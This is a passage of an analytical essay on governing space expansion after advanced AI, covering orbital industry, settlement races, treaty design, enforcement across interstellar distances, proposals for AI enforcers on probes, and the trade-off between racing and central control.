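Article II of the Outer Space Treaty formally applies to every star, since the treaty has no outer limit. But a government supervising a company ten light-years away would wait 20 years for the answer to each question. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

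Companies are already planning to put more industry in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, and Google plans to test AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. *Space Sustainability* (2026) counts 12,812 active payloads in orbit in 2025, so SpaceX's plan would multiply the number by almost 80. At 100 kilowatts each, SpaceX's satellites would use nearly twice as much power as all the data centres on Earth did in 2025, but less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

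Safe orbits are scarce at this scale, though sunlight is not. In 2009 a dead satellite hit a working one at an altitude of 790 kilometres, spreading debris to altitudes between 200 and 1,700 kilometres. An operator who avoids leaving debris pays the full cost, while competitors share the benefit. Lauren Tokos, in a commentary listed on Brookings' *Space exploration* page, called the "feasibility gap" of orbital data centres a governance risk. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) adds that AI will concentrate the space market further, which would leave decisions about orbits to fewer companies.

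### From a head start to permanent power

Forethought worries that if AI makes industry in space grow quickly, a country or company that took the solar system's resources first could come to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a space race to the expansion of Russia, which was a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s and had 50 times as much territory by 1900. Russia has been through revolutions and collapses since then, but it is still powerful, largely because of that land.

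Six doublings of human energy use would produce enough waste heat to warm the Earth by about 2 degrees, whereas the Sun's output would allow 44 doublings. If countries agreed to limit waste heat, as they would have good reason to do, space would be the obvious place to get ahead. If nothing limits growth on Earth, a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* may be right to doubt that space would add much, because an economy could grow enough here to get a decisive lead.

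Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. Its options include bans on owning certain resources, a requirement for many countries to approve each claim, and informal norms. The rules could be designed to take effect only after an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. The essay also suggests that any new space treaty should require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes clarifying that the existing treaty forbids "seizers keepers", the principle that whoever grabs a resource keeps it.

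The 1 per cent trigger needs a careful definition. Satellite navigation brought in $308 billion in 2024, about 0.3 per cent of the world economy. A trigger that counted such services could go off long before anyone mined an asteroid. If it counted only industry that uses materials and energy from beyond the Earth, it might go off too late. A space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1 per cent of the Earth's present economy to its full size in less than seven years, whereas countries spent nine years negotiating the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. They would therefore need to write the rules in advance and leave only the start date open.

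Making the first agreement temporary might help. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and took four more years to bring those into force. Countries were more willing to join because the interim agreements didn't commit them permanently.

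Few officials discuss any of this, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests this could be an advantage, since it may be easiest to agree on issues that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. Countries might accept a clause now that they would contest once they had something immediate at stake.

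Negotiating a treaty against conflict over space resources could also encourage governments to prepare for that conflict. Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, try to explain why governments subsidize research that would help their companies seize resources by force, even though international law makes the governments liable for the damage. In their model, a government with more dangerous companies can demand better terms in the treaty that outlaws conflict. An early treaty would leave less time for such preparation.

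### Catching a ship that has left

A treaty on settlement would be hard to enforce after anyone broke it. If a ship leaves at speed v and the police leave a time d later at speed w, they catch it at a distance of

vwd / (w − v)

provided that w is greater than v. The table gives the distance for a ship with a head start of one year, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Speed of the ship | Police at 0.999c catch it after | A radio order reaches it after |
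|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 light-year | 1 light-year |
| 0.9c | 9 light-years | 9 light-years |
| 0.99c | 110 light-years | 99 light-years |
| 0.999c | never | 999 light-years |

*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers how fugitives and weaker groups would behave under these conditions. It concludes that competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand massively to claim as many resources as possible.

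Fugitives cannot rely on speed alone to escape, because they have to stop somewhere. Police who set off a year later at the same speed arrive a year later, so if a new settlement takes 40 years to get going, they will arrive while it is still being built. The fugitives would do better to send a thousand ships to a thousand stars, since the police would then need a thousand ships too and would have to know each one's destination. A group that stays ahead for long enough can escape permanently. *Space races* notes that it could settle galaxies that were still just within its reach but had passed beyond the reach of anyone who started later.

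A government could respond by expanding first. If loyal settlers already held every star within range, a fugitive would have nowhere to settle. But the government would then have to send out settlers and keep them loyal, which is the problem it was trying to avoid.

### Rules that travel with the ships

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent enforcer, because punishing anyone across intergalactic distances would be difficult. If settlers conquered an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to hear about it and respond, and each would prefer to leave that to someone else. The enforcer would always be stronger than anyone else in its colony and would inspect heavy industry there. Every departing ship would have to carry a copy of the enforcer and follow whatever rules people had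 agreed on to prevent wasteful racing. Otherwise the colony would govern itself.

Such rules could be simple. In Wei Dai's game, for example, enforcers on both sides would only have to block the burning, and both players would be better off. Enforcers could also make trade possible between distant colonies. Otherwise, someone in the Milky Way who pays a partner in the Andromeda galaxy would wait over 2 million years to find out the partner had cheated.

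Enforcers have to be ready before any ship leaves that could win a race to claim resources. Forethought warns that colonists could outrun or overpower an enforcer sent after them.

A simpler arrangement would be a single expedition shared by all the rivals. Without competitors, it could travel at whatever speed used the least fuel and divide each star system on arrival. But one rival could secretly send a ship to get there first. Accelerating a single kilogram to 87 per cent of the speed of light takes at least 25 terawatt-hours, or about seven hours of the world's electricity generation, so nobody could easily hide such a launch today. The Sun emits that much energy in a quarter of a nanosecond, so a rival with a swarm of collectors around it could hide a launch much more easily. Rivals could therefore check each other's promises much more easily before they started building in space.

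They could instead travel separately but agree beforehand on who gets what. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence, people receive claims to space resources and can sell them. The July 2026 essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that whoever is rich when AI arrives would buy up the galaxies and own them forever. It cites the precedent of Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. The essay suggests banning the sale of claims, or allocating only the stars within 1,000 light-years now and deciding later about each further shell of 1,000 light-years.

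Allocating in stages would lose very little. The first shell contains roughly 17 million stars, less than one part in a hundred trillion of those within reach, so nearly all of them would remain to be allocated. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that even waiting a thousand years to settle the rest would lose only 0.00002 per cent. Deciding who counted as a person in the later rounds would be harder. If everyone got an equal share, people could copy themselves before each round, and one commenter expected this to break the scheme. The essay's author replied that all the copies of one person could share a single claim. That rule would be less clear a century after the copying, when the copies had led different lives.

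All of these divisions would need enforcement at the start, because settlers would have to leave alone stars that belonged to somebody else or to nobody yet. A singleton, such as a world government or an alliance of copied minds, could make them do so. It could also organize a shared expedition or install the enforcers. The advantage of a singleton, and the main objection to it, is that nobody has to bargain with it.

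### Attack and defence between stars

Once settlers have reached their shares, they may not need an enforcer to protect them, because defenders seem to have the advantage between stars, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Forethought notes that defenders' advantages on Earth have always been temporary, as new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. But a civilization that had already invented everything useful would not face new weapons.

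Attackers and defenders each have some physical advantages. An attacker who wants a star system has to slow down to take it, and defenders can scatter grit in the way. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, hitting a single gram of grit releases the energy of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. An attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't have to slow down. A one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit with far more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons, and if it came from ten light-years away, the light from its launch would arrive only 37 days before the projectile. Such an attack is a serious danger to people living on a planet, but much less serious for a civilization spread over billions of separate collectors.

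Defence therefore looks strong against theft but weaker against destruction, which gains an aggressor nothing in a race for resources.

The original division of resources matters more when territory is easier to defend than to attack. An agreement then has to hold only until everyone has landed, because each side can protect its own share after that. But a side that cheats by landing first in another's share is equally hard to remove. If attack is easier, no division lasts without continuing enforcement, and settlers would have to keep spending on weapons. An agreement is most valuable when defence is strong and everyone monitors departures closely.

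Strong defences also protect people who misuse what they own. Forethought lists two dangers besides racing. A civilization might create suffering on an enormous scale while its neighbours were unable to intervene, or it might destroy everybody, for example by triggering vacuum decay. Empty space would then collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Damon Binder, who made the estimates of industrial growth, puts the chance that someone could trigger it deliberately at about 25 per cent.

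### The case against central control

Robin Hanson expects a future world government to have both good and selfish reasons for stopping settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that independent colonies would lower the status of the people who run the central government. He also thinks that when government fails at a task, people rarely give up on the task and usually increase the government's budget and powers, as they did with the war on drugs. A ban introduced to prevent waste could last for millions of years. If the civilization ever met aliens who had been expanding all that time, it would be at a great disadvantage.

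A ban would also have to work perfectly. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people a year escaped from North Korea, which has the world's strictest limits on emigration, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that to zero forever. The example is weaker now, because arrivals in South Korea fell from about 2,900 in 2009 to a little over 200 in 2024, after the North tightened its border. A tyranny can therefore stop nearly all escapes, though at a terrible cost to everyone living under it.

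A single escape from a ban on settling space matters most when no one else has settled there, because the fugitives can then take everything, whereas they would find little left to take if regulated settlers already held the stars. A permanent ban is therefore both a fragile and an oppressive way to protect the commons.

The forum post *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government in the solar system could rule settlements beyond the nearest few stars, so a government that feared independent colonies might bring resources home instead of settling there. Over long distances this could be more wasteful than the race, because the journey home would use up most of the mass.

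Enforcers on every probe would leave more freedom than a ban, but they would have to be extremely reliable. If each of 3 × 10²¹ star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a faulty enforcer, three billion enforcers would fail. A failure deep inside settled space might not lead to a race, because the neighbours would already own everything nearby, but it would still be disastrous if a single colony could trigger vacuum decay. If all the enforcers were identical, one flaw could affect every colony at once, but varying their designs would raise the chance that at least one is flawed.

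Forethought wants the enforcers to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone. Whoever captured the vote could then rewrite the law in every colony that the message reached. Forethought accepts that a code is dangerous if it is too easy to change, and could block moral progress if it is too hard to change. It would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers could enforce only a narrow code. It also suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies.

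The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that expansion into space could lead to both interplanetary war and totalitarian rule. In *Brightening the skies*, Crawford (2022) responds by proposing a federal government that would handle common dangers and leave the rest to its members. A federation could work within the solar system, where messages take hours, but it would be much harder between stars. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, whereas a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

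Whether control is worth the danger depends partly on how much a race would waste. Suppose that a race has a chance q of being ruinous and would then burn a share w of everything, and that central control would prevent this but add a chance p of a permanent tyranny that destroyed a share ℓ of the future's value. Control is worth having if

qw > pℓ

Ord estimates q at about 30 per cent. If w is 80 per cent and tyranny would destroy everything of value (ℓ = 1), control is worth having as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 24 percentage points. If Sandberg is right that racing for speed would use less than a thousandth of a galaxy, and nothing else about the race is wasteful, that limit falls to 0.1 percentage points at most. A tyranny that filled the stars with suffering would be worse than an empty universe, so ℓ could be greater than 1, which would lower both limits.

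On these numbers, the waste from racing is a weak reason to create a permanent central power, and the risk of vacuum decay is a stronger one. If Binder's estimate of 25 per cent is right, and billions of independent civilizations would almost certainly include one willing to trigger vacuum decay, leaving them unsupervised would put about a quarter of the future at risk, even if nobody raced.

The case for a temporary delay is better, because waiting would lose so little and would give people time to learn whether they could build enforcers with narrow powers. Hanson's warning applies here too, since a government that controlled every launch might keep finding reasons to extend the delay. Forethought's general remedy for such laws is an expiry date. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A ban on leaving the solar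 system could lapse unless most countries voted to renew it, though they would have to be free to vote against the government that enforced it.
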